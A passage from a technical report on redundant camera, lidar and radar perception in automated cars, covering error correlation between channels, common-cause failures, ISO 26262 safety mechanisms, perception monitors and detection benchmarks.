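When failures are rare, p² is tiny, so the second term dominates even if ρ is small. Dividing by p gives the chance that one channel has failed when the other has, which is about p + ρ. A correlation of 0.4 therefore means that the second channel also fails in about 40% of the cases the first one misses and catches the other 60%.

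With Weast's rate of 1 in 10,000 for each channel, the formula gives:

| Error correlation | Chance that both fail in the same hour | Average time between joint failures | Share of one channel's failures that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million hours | 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 2 in 100 million | 50 million hours | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 1 million hours | 99% |
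| 0.25 | 2.5 in 100,000 | 40,000 hours | 75% |
| 0.6 | 6 in 100,000 | 17,000 hours | 40% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 hours | 0% |

To meet Weast's target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, a system has to keep the correlation below 0.0009. In the 2017 paper's terms, a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a c of about 100, and a correlation of 0.6 to a c of about 6,000.

The product rule overestimates how often unrelated failures coincide, because it counts two failures as joint if they fall in the same hour, although many last only a second or so. Two unrelated one-second failures would overlap about once in 180 billion hours. Chance overlaps are negligible for brief failures, so nearly all the real joint failures would come from something that affects both channels at once.

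### What small neural networks show

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, asked how many labelled images are needed to prove that a perception system is safer than human drivers. They started from German road deaths in 2019, which imply at least 250 million kilometres of driving per fatal crash. They assumed that the public would want automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer, and that perception could be allowed to cause only a tenth to a half of the remaining deaths. Other assumptions, such as how far a car has to move before a new image adds new information, further widen the range of estimates for the number of images.

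| What engineers test | Labelled images needed, most favourable assumptions | Least favourable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system at once | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | 99 billion |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | 2 billion |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | 490 trillion |
| Three channels with correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion | 94 trillion |

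Labelling 1.5 trillion images would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Independent channels make the task feasible, at least in the favourable case. But with a correlation of only 0.01, two channels need about 700 times as many images as two independent ones, which removes most of the saving.

Gottschalk and colleagues then trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or tiny photographs of animals and machines, and recorded which images each network got wrong. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. When each learned from a different half of the images, the correlations fell to about 0.58 and 0.66. Giving the networks different structures or different random starting values made almost no difference.

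Separately trained networks are correlated partly because some images are harder than others. To account for this, the researchers grouped the images by how uncertain the networks were and measured the correlation within each group. In the most uncertain eighth of the images, it fell to about 0.25, which is still far from independence.

They also tried to train the networks to fail more independently, by penalising a network for repeating its partner's mistakes. Strong penalties pushed the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked best, leaving the correlation near 0.5 and making the pair, acting together, almost one percentage point more accurate.

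Different views of the same object helped more. Five networks each looked at a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, a rough stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25. At least one of the five was right in 97% of cases, compared with almost 100% expected if they had failed independently. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded that with correlations like these, the necessary test data could be cut by a factor of ten at most.

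These were toy tasks with no camera, lidar or radar, and the networks got between 8% and about 34% of images wrong. Real sensors differ in their physics, so their errors could be much less correlated than errors on two views of a digit. But the experiments do show that separate development isn't enough to make errors independent.

### What real cameras and lidar show

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on real drives from the nuScenes dataset. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors found it, only one did, or neither did. They don't give an error correlation, but one follows from their counts:

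| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The camera is most useful close to the car. Within 10 metres it found two-thirds of the objects that the lidar missed, but beyond 50 metres it found only 6%. Distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect because they cover few pixels and return few lidar points.

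The camera's success at finding objects the lidar missed also varied by type. It found 30% of the missed traffic cones, 27% of the missed pedestrians and only 10% of the missed trucks. Trucks are so large that the lidar seldom misses one in plain view. The ones it does miss are probably far away or mostly hidden, and the camera has trouble with those too.

The miss rates look high partly because of how Cao and colleagues counted misses. They included distant and largely hidden objects, and they counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by more than 30% when seen from above, so spotting a pedestrian with a camera but misjudging her distance by a metre counts as a miss. They also counted frame by frame, without tracking, and didn't test radar. Both detectors were trained on the same dataset's labels, which a developer of separate channels could avoid.

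A more basic difficulty is that these misses are common, while Mobileye's argument concerns failures that happen once in 10,000 hours. Within 10 metres, the two detectors missed the same object 1.8 times as often as independence predicts. If that ratio also held for rare failures, two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together about once in 56 million hours, which would barely weaken Mobileye's argument. If the correlation of 0.16 held instead, they would fail together about once in 62,000 hours, or about 900 times as often, even though both estimates are based on the same measurements.

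Neither the correlation nor the ratio stayed constant in the data. From the farthest distance band to the nearest, misses became rarer, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.16, and the ratio rose from 1.2 to 1.8. For very rare failures, the true value may lie between the two extrapolations, but that range is too wide to support a safety claim.

### Why separately built channels fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. In the 1980s, some hoped to make programs reliable by having several people write the same program separately, then taking a vote among the versions' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile-defence system, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test inputs.

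Every version gave the right answer more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On the worst of these inputs, eight versions failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and people working separately had made mistakes on the same special cases.

If some hours of driving are harder for both channels, their failures will be correlated even if nothing else connects them. Suppose one hour in 100 is hard, perhaps because of heavy spray or an unusual vehicle. In a hard hour each channel has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the other, and in easy hours neither ever fails. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 hours on average. Both fail in the same hour with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is 100 times the product of their failure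 rates. The correlation is about 0.01. If hard hours are ten times rarer but each channel fails in 10% of them, each still fails once in 10,000 hours, but the correlation rises to about 0.1.

BMW's engineers found the same dependence in their own sensors. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The engineers' experiments showed that sensor performance depends strongly on the driving scenario, so they treat the scenario as a common cause. For example, a stationary object may be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one.

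### Common causes

A *common-cause failure* is one event or flaw that makes several channels fail together. To trace such causes, it helps to know where sensor faults come from. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by origin:

| Category | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Damage or ageing inside the sensor | A lidar's laser loses power and its range shrinks |
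| Environmental | Outside conditions | Low sun blinds a camera, or mud covers a lidar's window |
| Calibration | Wrong or drifting values for the sensor's position or optics | A mounting shifts and the whole point cloud turns with it |
| Software | Errors in the sensor's built-in software | A camera keeps sending the same old frame |
| Synergistic | Several faults that make each other worse | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which then condenses |

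Possenti and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental conditions. If the sun blinds a camera, for example, the radar still measures distances. They argue that the assumption can fail for three other kinds of fault. After a calibration fault, each sensor appears healthy, but their positions no longer agree. A software fault can delay or corrupt data before fusion. A synergistic fault may look like ordinary clutter, so a monitor designed to catch single faults can miss it.

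Their taxonomy comes with a toolkit that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded data. The toolkit treats each sensor's data separately and adds at most one fault to each frame, though that fault may be synergistic. Engineers can use it to see how a fault affects a channel, but not how often two channels fail together on the road. The taxonomy also leaves out errors by the neural networks that process the sensor data, and these include some of the most likely common causes of failure.

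Fog degrades both cameras and lidar but hardly affects radar, which is a good reason to put radar in the channel without cameras. If that channel needs lidar to outline objects, though, fog weakens both channels at once. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so the car sees obstacles later and needs more room to stop. Modelling the two effects as independent would underestimate the risk.

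Calibration errors can affect both channels at once, because both report positions relative to the same car. If a workshop calibrates every sensor with a badly aligned target, all of them will be wrong in the same direction and still agree with one another. Comparing sensors is also a limited check when only one has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) tested fusion detectors with the lidar turned by 3 degrees relative to the car, and then with the camera turned by 3 degrees the other way, so the misalignment between the two sensors was the same in both tests. Turning the lidar sharply reduced detection performance, but turning the camera had little effect. A monitor that measures only the angle between the sensors can't distinguish these two cases.

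If both channels get their time from the same clock, an error in that clock affects both. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit simulates camera and lidar data that arrive 0.1 to 0.8 seconds late, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 to 16 metres.

Developers often train camera and lidar networks on the same labelled boxes. If the people who drew the boxes left out overturned vehicles, both networks learn to treat those vehicles as background. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, separate training data lowered the correlation for letters only from 0.71 to 0.58.

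Two channels that share a processor or power supply both stop when it fails. Even channels on separate computers send their results to a shared component that decides what the car does, and a fault there can affect both. Mobileye reduces this risk by checking each channel's model separately against the company's driving rules.

**Rare objects.** An object can be hard for any sensor to detect because it is small, far away or unlike anything in the training data. *FOMO-3D* (2026) shows a busy motorway scene in which an image detector, a lidar detector and a detector that combines the two all miss the same two traffic cones. The image detector hadn't trained on that dataset's labels, so shared labels can't explain its miss. Detectors with different sensors and training can therefore miss the same object, though one scene can't show how common this is.

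Some of these causes have clear remedies, such as separate power supplies and clocks. For errors that networks learn, one option is a channel that doesn't use learning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a main path with several neural networks that vote, backed up by a second path with conventional, deterministic algorithms. Like the simple lidar-only detector described earlier, the second path could flag obstacles that the networks never learned to recognise. It still depends on its sensor, so it can't help if fog blocks the laser pulses.

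### Proving that the correlation is low enough

To show that its own two channels are different enough, a developer would need about as much data as the two-channel design was supposed to save.

Suppose engineers test two channels for a million hours, and each fails about 100 times. If the radar-lidar channel works every time the camera channel fails, they can be 95% confident that it shares no more than about 3% of the camera channel's failures. That puts the rate of joint failures below about 3 in a million hours. They would get the same limit by testing the whole car for a million hours without a joint failure. Measuring the correlation doesn't reduce the testing needed, because all the evidence about it comes from counting joint failures.

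Gottschalk and colleagues proved a general version of this. The random error in a measured correlation is about 1/√N after N tests. To benefit fully from redundancy, the correlation must be no larger than p, the failure rate of a single channel. Showing this takes about

N ≈ z² / p²

tests, even if the true correlation is exactly zero. Here z depends on the confidence required and is 1.645 for a 95% one-sided limit. The joint failure rate that engineers want to prove is also p², so the number of tests is about what a direct test of the whole system would need. For Mobileye's figures, the formula gives 270 million hours, compared with 300 million for the direct test.

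Comparing the channels doesn't solve this either. When one channel reports a pedestrian and the other doesn't, engineers know that one channel is wrong, and they can easily collect such cases from a whole fleet. But when both channels miss a pedestrian, there is no disagreement to find, so engineers need another source of information, such as human labels or a collision.

The BMW framework partly addresses this problem. Werling and colleagues start with a simplified example in which a car brakes if two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their errors are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to react is about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing this takes roughly a hundredth of the data needed to test the whole system. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors would raise the estimate to as much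 as 6.7 in 100,000.

For each dangerous scenario, they therefore also look for the factors that influence each channel, such as the angle of the car ahead or the amount of rain, and measure the effects in experiments on a test track. They keep even a weak factor in the model if it affects several channels. Simulations then combine the channels' performance under the same conditions, so a wet road or a stationary obstacle affects all of them in the same run.

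It is much easier to believe that channels fail independently once the known shared factors are fixed than that they do so in general. But this is still an assumption, and it covers only the causes that engineers have thought to include. It also suits a system that drives slowly in motorway traffic jams better than one that has to handle everything on a city street.

### What a partly independent channel is worth

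Despite these objections, a second channel doesn't have to be independent to prevent crashes. The chance that both channels fail is roughly ρ, the correlation between their failures, times the chance that one does. When ρ is 0.6, the second channel still prevents 40% of the failures that the first would have had alone. It prevents 75% when ρ is 0.25 and 99% when ρ is 0.01. In Cao and colleagues' data, adding the camera to the lidar cut the misses within 10 metres by two-thirds, from 15.6% to 5.2%. That is a large gain, even though independent failures would have brought the rate down to 2.9%.

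The reply is right about safety, but the argument about testing still fails. If a company has shown only that each channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours, and knows nothing about how the failures are correlated, it can guarantee only that both channels fail together less than once in 10,000 hours. The real rate may be thousands of times lower, but to claim that, the company has to test the whole system for longer or give good reasons why common causes of failure are rare.

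Correlation also affects which improvements reduce joint failures most. If two channels fail independently, halving the failure rate of each cuts joint failures to a quarter. When most joint failures have shared causes, it only halves them, and only if the correlation stays the same. If engineers fix only the failures that the other channel already catches, joint failures don't become rarer at all. A developer with two good channels may therefore gain more from studying the few cases that both miss than from improving either channel's score.

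## What makes a function a safety mechanism

When one channel misses a pedestrian, a second channel that detects them can prevent a crash only if the car acts on the detection in time. Safety engineers call technology that does this kind of job a *safety mechanism*. The term comes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for *functional safety*, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts.

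### Detecting a fault and reacting in time

CCAM Taxonomy's *Safety mechanism* (2025) reproduces the ISO 26262 definition of a safety mechanism as a technical solution that detects faults and limits their effect, tolerates them, or controls or avoids the failures they cause. It is meant to keep the function working, or to bring the system into a safe state and hold it there.

A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. For example, water in a camera's connector can corrupt the image data, so that a pedestrian disappears from the list of objects. A typical safety mechanism attaches a checksum to every image, detects when the checksum no longer matches the data, and signals the planner to stop using that camera. The car then slows down and searches for a place to stop. For a car with no driver to take over, the safe state is usually a *minimal risk condition*, such as being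 stopped at the roadside.

ISO 26262 also sets a time limit, separately from its definition of a safety mechanism. The *fault-tolerant time interval* runs from the fault to the earliest harm it could cause if nothing intervened, and detection and reaction together have to fit inside it. In Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example, 1.4 seconds of missed frames made a crash unavoidable. If a mechanism runs its test every 0.3 seconds and waits for a second failed test before acting, 0.6 seconds can pass before it commands the brakes. A correct detection can be useless if the response is late, as with the Uber test car in Tempe, whose software suppressed hard braking for a second.

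### Splitting a strict requirement between two channels

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D demanding the most thorough development and testing. The grade depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. Braking for pedestrians in a driverless car would probably rate a D.

Engineers can reduce that burden through *decomposition*. They assign the requirement to two elements, each able to meet it alone, and develop both to a lower grade. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, for example, one for the camera channel and one for the radar-lidar channel. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that the two elements must be sufficiently independent, and that if they aren't, each keeps the original ASIL D.

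To show independence, engineers carry out a *dependent failure analysis*, which the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes as a search for any single event or cause that could defeat the required independence. The analysis covers common-cause failures and *cascading failures*, in which one part's failure causes another to fail. Separate computers and power supplies help two channels pass this analysis. But a camera and a lidar can miss the same distant car with nothing broken in either, as the nuScenes data showed. ISO excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when none of its parts has failed, from Part 9 of the standard, which contains the splitting rules. The 2019 paper therefore proposes extending the analysis to the shortcomings of the technology itself.

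### Why a missed pedestrian is usually not a fault

When a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, the camera, the chip and the program have usually all worked as designed, but what the network learned in training produced the wrong answer. Engineers call this a *performance insufficiency*, a limit of a function that causes harm although no component is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, restricts the standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, which excludes this kind of miss. Some misses do come from faults, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the network's learned numbers, or when a programmer swaps two colour channels.

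*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes a deeper mismatch between ISO 26262 and learned perception. The standard assumes that engineers can specify everything a function should do and then check the function against the specification. Nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like in pixels, so a set of training examples has to stand in for the specification. The usual mechanisms against faults, such as checksums and processor self-tests, don't help either, because they will still pass when the network wrongly classifies the road as empty with high confidence.

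ISO 21448, titled *safety of the intended functionality*, deals with this second kind of danger. Engineers have to look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a poorly reflecting coat, that turn a known or suspected weakness into dangerous behaviour. They can then improve the function, restrict where the car drives itself, or show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The first version, from 2019, was written for driver assistance. Hoss and colleagues note that, according to its own text, it was probably not sufficient for higher levels of automation. The full standard of 2022 covers all levels.

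Other documents add further duties:

| Document | Version | What it means for redundant perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Control faults, and prove independence before splitting a requirement |
| ISO 21448 | First full edition, 2022 | Find the conditions in which healthy sensors and software miss things |
| UL 4600, for vehicles that drive without human supervision | Third edition, 2023 | Argue, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe |
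| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | First edition, 2024 | Extend both ISO approaches to errors that come from machine learning |
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | Cover a minimum field of view, and detect conditions that shorten it |

None of these standards and regulations requires lidar or a set number of sensors. UL 4600 comes closest to addressing missed detections directly. The draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed required developers to support any claim of adequate perception with at least the rates of misses and false alarms. The UN rule for lane keeping requires the car to detect when its sensing range shrinks, which is the detection half of a safety mechanism.

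ISO (2018) lists a new version of ISO 26262 Part 9 as in development. A UN working party adopted a draft global regulation for automated driving systems on 23 January 2026. The draft still needed formal approval from the UN's vehicle-regulation forum when *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* appeared that June.

### Fusion, tracking and maps against the definition

Fusion, tracking and maps are part of the car's normal perception. The car uses them on every frame, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and they can hide a problem as easily as reveal it.

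When the lidar detects an object and the camera doesn't, object-level fusion either keeps the object or drops it. Either way, the planner receives a list with no sign of the disagreement. Fusion becomes a safety mechanism if the software also checks whether the camera should have detected the object, flags the conflict, and slows the car until the conflict is resolved. The software must also detect the loss of a whole sensor. These checks are harder with a network that merges features from the sensors, because it produces only one list and leaves no separate results to compare. Such a network needs a separate output for each sensor or a second detector outside it.

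When an object is briefly not detected, a tracker can fill the gap with predicted positions. If the planner can't distinguish these from measured positions, it may pass a cyclist with a normal margin even though the car hasn't measured her position for a second. The tracker would act as a safety mechanism if it detected that an object had disappeared while nothing was blocking the view and kept reporting it with growing uncertainty, and if the planner then left more room or prepared to stop.

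A map shows where the car should expect to detect a traffic light. In the Toronto traffic-light system, the map improved accuracy but didn't guard against a missed light. A map becomes a safety mechanism when the software treats the failure to detect an expected light as a warning and the car prepares to stop.

### Is it enough to tolerate an error silently?

The definition gives some support to a broader view, because it includes tolerating faults and maintaining the intended function, neither of which requires an alarm. The standard example is error-correcting memory, which engineers readily count as a safety mechanism. It stores a few extra bits with each number and uses them to repair a flipped bit, so the program can continue. On this view, a lidar that fills in for a blind camera is also a safety mechanism.

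A lasting fault that goes unreported uses up the redundancy without anyone knowing. Under ISO 26262, safety mechanisms should also keep faults from staying hidden, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a camera and a lidar each break down once in 10,000 hours, independently, and either is enough to drive on. If nobody notices a broken sensor until a service every 500 hours, the chance that both break between two services is (500 / 10,000)², or 1 in 400. That is one double breakdown in 200,000 hours. If the car detects the first breakdown and stops within a minute, the second sensor has to fail during that minute, and the rate drops to about one in 3 billion hours, which makes the same pair of sensors 15,000 times as safe.

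Silently tolerating a single missed frame is easier to defend, because nothing is broken and the next frame will probably be right. The detector in the stopped-car example missed 5.2% of frames, so a car that reacted to every gap would do so about every two seconds. But the tracker is tolerating a performance insufficiency, which falls outside the ISO 26262 definition even on its broadest reading. The designer also has to decide how long a gap may last before the car stops treating it as normal.

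### Checks between modules

One way to add detection is to compare the outputs of the modules the car already has. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, did this for Baidu's Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulator. They compared the object lists from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the fusion software in pairs. Each of the six pairs had three tests, making 18 in all, which ran every 0.3 seconds:

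- Do both lists contain the same number of objects in the area that both modules cover?
- Are matching objects within 2.5 metres of each other?
- Do matching objects have the same class?

A *diagnostic graph* links each test to the errors that could make it fail. If the lidar, the radar and the fused list agree with one another but not with the camera, the simplest explanation is a camera error. A program searches the graph for the smallest or most probable set of errors that fits all the test results.

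The monitor correctly judged whether anything was wrong in 89% of 165 test samples. The best version reached 93% using two successive moments. For a single moment, the elaborate methods had no advantage over raising an alarm whenever any test failed. The graph was more useful for identifying which module had gone wrong. The most accurate method for this task was right about 85% of the time when it reported an error, but it found only 67% of the errors present.

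The tests can also miss errors. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports an object that isn't there elsewhere in the same area, both lists have the same length and the first test passes.

Identifying which module is wrong requires at least three modules. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) takes this result from 1960s work on computers that test one another. To identify up to t faulty modules with certainty, a system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, each tested by at least t others. If a camera and a lidar disagree, the system can therefore tell that one of them is wrong, but not which. Adding a radar lets it identify the faulty sensor only if no more than one of the three is wrong. If the camera and lidar both miss a deer that the radar detects, a majority vote will wrongly treat the radar's detection as false.

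Something similar happened in a simulated test with a deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. But the deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, where both the lidar and the camera missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. In ten further runs, in varying light and weather, the warning came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

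Antonante and colleagues do not specify a fallback, meaning what the car should do after an alarm, so their monitor is only half of a safety mechanism. Ferreira and Fallahi point out that a car that must keep driving after losing a sensor, even at reduced speed, needs far more working parts than one that only has to stop safely. They therefore choose the fallback before deciding which parts need a backup. The fallback also has to keep working through the failure that triggers it. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, designers typically run it on a separate small processor with two cores that check each other's work, so it keeps running if the main AI computer stalls.

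### A simple detector beside the network

A disagreement is easier to resolve if engineers can prove in advance when one of the detectors will be right. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) puts an older lidar algorithm, which involves no learning, alongside the Apollo system. The algorithm compares lidar points from neighbouring beams. If the line between them is nearly level, it treats the surface as road, and if the line rises steeply, it reports an obstacle. It doesn't classify the obstacle, because a car can avoid something without knowing what it is.

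Since this is plain geometry, the researchers could derive a minimum height, rising with distance, above which the algorithm always detects an obstacle under stated conditions. If the main network's list lacks such an obstacle and the car could hit it, the safety layer brakes. The guarantee holds below a speed of

v = √((B·L)² + 2·B·D) − B·L

where B is the braking deceleration, L the delay before braking and D the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 75 centimetres high, with B at 7.5 m/s² and L at a hundredth of a second, they calculated a limit of 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. This corresponds to a D of about 21 metres. Such a short delay is optimistic. With 0.2 seconds the limit falls to 59 km/h, and on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², to 44 km/h.

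The researchers then ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. It found 7,402 of 7,565 objects that posed a collision risk. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to oversized labels and 10 to split-up boxes, which left no real misses. In simulation, they deleted a stationary car from the main network's output. Below the speed limit, the results were the same as for a car that braked from the start.

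The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away, so it excludes a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The design also causes needless stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested it with an undetected obstacle in the next lane, and the car finished its route in 1 run out of 10. When the safety layer could use the main system's lane markings to tell which lane the obstacle was in, the car finished 7 out of 10. With the obstacle in its own lane, the car crashed every time using the main network alone, but never with either version of the safety layer. In a separate simulator, the safety layer passed the missed obstacle to the planner instead of just braking, and the car drove around it in 29 of 39 runs.

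Using the main system's outputs in this way is risky, and Bansal and colleagues worked out when it is allowed. The safety layer may use an output only if the function that produces it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it, as with lane detection. If the safety layer and the obstacle detector both get their lidar points from a program that removes noise, and that program deletes a pedestrian, the detector misses her and the safety layer may miss her too. The paper proves that the guarantee no longer holds in such a design. The rule still leaves a gap, because lane and obstacle detection may share an earlier stage, and the guarantee doesn't apply if that stage corrupts both.

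### Checking the planned path

Waymo's onboard validation layer, at the end of the processing chain, can be a safety mechanism against bad planning because it can both detect an unsafe path and block it. But if its only information about the road is the main system's list of objects, it will miss every object that the main system missed.

Waymo describes the layer as independent and AI-based, but doesn't explain where the layer gets its information about the road. To catch a missed pedestrian, the layer needs to get sensor data directly, such as raw lidar points that show something solid on the planned path. An AI-based checker can also have performance insufficiencies, so Bansal and colleagues chose an algorithm they could analyse.

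### Two seconds to decide

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its lidar reports an object in its lane two seconds ahead. The camera covers the same spot and reports nothing. The object is 28 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s², the figure from the deer test, takes 16 metres, so the car can wait a little before braking hard. Ignoring the brakes' own delay, the time it has is

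time to decide = time to the object − v / (2B) = 2 − 13.9 / 12 ≈ 0.84 seconds

That is enough time for eight lidar scans, or two rounds of Antonante and colleagues' tests. Above 86 km/h the result is negative, so the car can no longer stop in time.

Ordinary fusion might never use those 0.84 seconds. With the figures from the Bayes example, an object detected only by the lidar has a 16% chance of being real, so a program with a 50% threshold deletes it. Even if the program accounted for low sun blinding the camera, the chance would be only 47%, and it would still delete the object. The planner then treats the lane as empty, and the car keeps its speed.

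A safety mechanism would start braking gently at once, before it knows which sensor is right. At 3 m/s², this is a mild inconvenience if the object turns out to be spray. It also lengthens the time to decide from 0.84 to 2.2 seconds, because the car is losing speed while it gathers evidence. What it does next depends on what it finds:

| What the car finds while slowing | Response |
|---|---|
| Glare or dirt is spoiling the camera's view | Trust the lidar and brake to a stop |
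| The radar also detects something there | Brake to a stop |
| The lidar object vanishes in the next scans, and the radar finds nothing | Release the brakes and record the event |
| The disagreement continues | Keep slowing, and brake hard before the time runs out |

The last row follows from the unequal harm of the two errors. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, but driving on with a 16% chance of hitting a person is far worse.

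The car also has to record disagreements between its sensors. A single lidar-only detection may not indicate a fault. But if the camera keeps missing objects that the lidar and radar both find, the car should treat the camera as failed and look for a safe place to stop, even if the car has braked correctly every time.

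## How much redundancy reduces missed detections

A car can only react to a disagreement between its sensors if at least one of them has detected the object. Most public measurements of how often a second sensor finds what the first one missed come from two collections of recorded drives with hand-labelled objects. *nuScenes* has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one lidar. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 20-second scenes from three American cities, recorded with five cameras and five lidars but no radar.

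### How the benchmarks score a detector

A benchmark compares a detector's boxes with the labelled ones. Two fractions describe the result:

recall = real objects detected / all real objects

precision = correct detections / all detections

Recall is one minus the miss rate, so a recall of 90% means 10 misses per 100 objects. False alarms lower precision. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

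*Average precision*, or AP, summarises this trade-off in one number. The benchmark tries many thresholds, plots precision p against recall r, and takes the area under the curve. In the Waymo version,

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max { p(r′) : r′ ≥ r } dr

For each recall r, the formula uses the highest precision that the detector reaches at a recall of r or higher. A perfect detector scores 100.

Sun and colleagues count a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 70% for vehicles or 50% for pedestrians. A typical car's box fails if it is about 37 centimetres too far to one side. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the two boxes' centres, because a slightly misplaced pedestrian box may not overlap the true one at all. It calculates AP with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then averages over these limits and over ten classes of object to get the *mean average precision*, or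 mAP. A class scores zero if the detector never reaches 10% recall and 10% precision together, so a detector with an mAP of zero may still have made a few correct detections.

nuScenes also has a broader score, NDS. Half of it is mAP. The other half depends on five kinds of error in the objects that the detector did find: position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as sitting or standing.

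### Why a higher score can hide more misses

Suppose two detectors search for the same 100 objects. The first finds 80 with no false alarms but never finds the other 20, so its AP is 80. The second finds 90, but 15% of its detections are false at every threshold, so its AP is 0.90 × 85 = 76.5. The first detector has the higher AP but misses twice as many objects.

A score can also rise without any new detections. If a detector finds every pedestrian but places each one 70 centimetres off, it fails the half-metre limit in nuScenes and passes the other three, for an AP of 75. Correcting the positions raises the AP to 100. Because mAP weights all ten classes equally, a gain of 10 points on traffic cones raises mAP by one point even if the detector misses as many pedestrians as before.

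Real results show the same problem. Sun and colleagues' lidar detector scored 80.1 for vehicles when they compared boxes from above, and 63.3 when they also compared heights. In the first nuScenes tests, a lidar detector and a camera detector had mAPs of 30.5 and 30.4, but the lidar detector scored 59.7 for pedestrians and 1.1 for bicycles, while the camera detector scored 37.0 and 24.5. When the nuScenes team added a tracker, the long gaps in the camera detector's tracks were shorter than any other detector's, including those of a lidar detector with a much higher mAP of 52.8. The camera detector's tracks broke often, but it was less likely to lose an object for several seconds, which is the more dangerous kind of miss.

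*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports that the nuScenes score leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar signal. In the Waymo test, Sun and colleagues ignored three-dimensional labels that contain no lidar points. If a pedestrian's dark coat absorbs so much of the laser light that no points come back, the Waymo test leaves her out, and detecting her with a camera does not raise the score. The benchmarks therefore tend to understate what a camera adds in the cases where the car depends on it most.

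AP has no fixed relationship to the number of crashes. The same gain in recall can make a large difference to safety or none, as the stopped-car example and the car-following simulation showed.

### Cameras, lidar and both together

In tests by Cao and colleagues on nuScenes, four networks that combined cameras and lidar scored an mAP between 67.3 and 72.1, compared with 65.5 for a lidar detector and 55.0 for a strong camera detector. The fairest comparison is between two versions of one design, TransFusion, which scored 65.5 with lidar alone and only 2 points more with cameras added.

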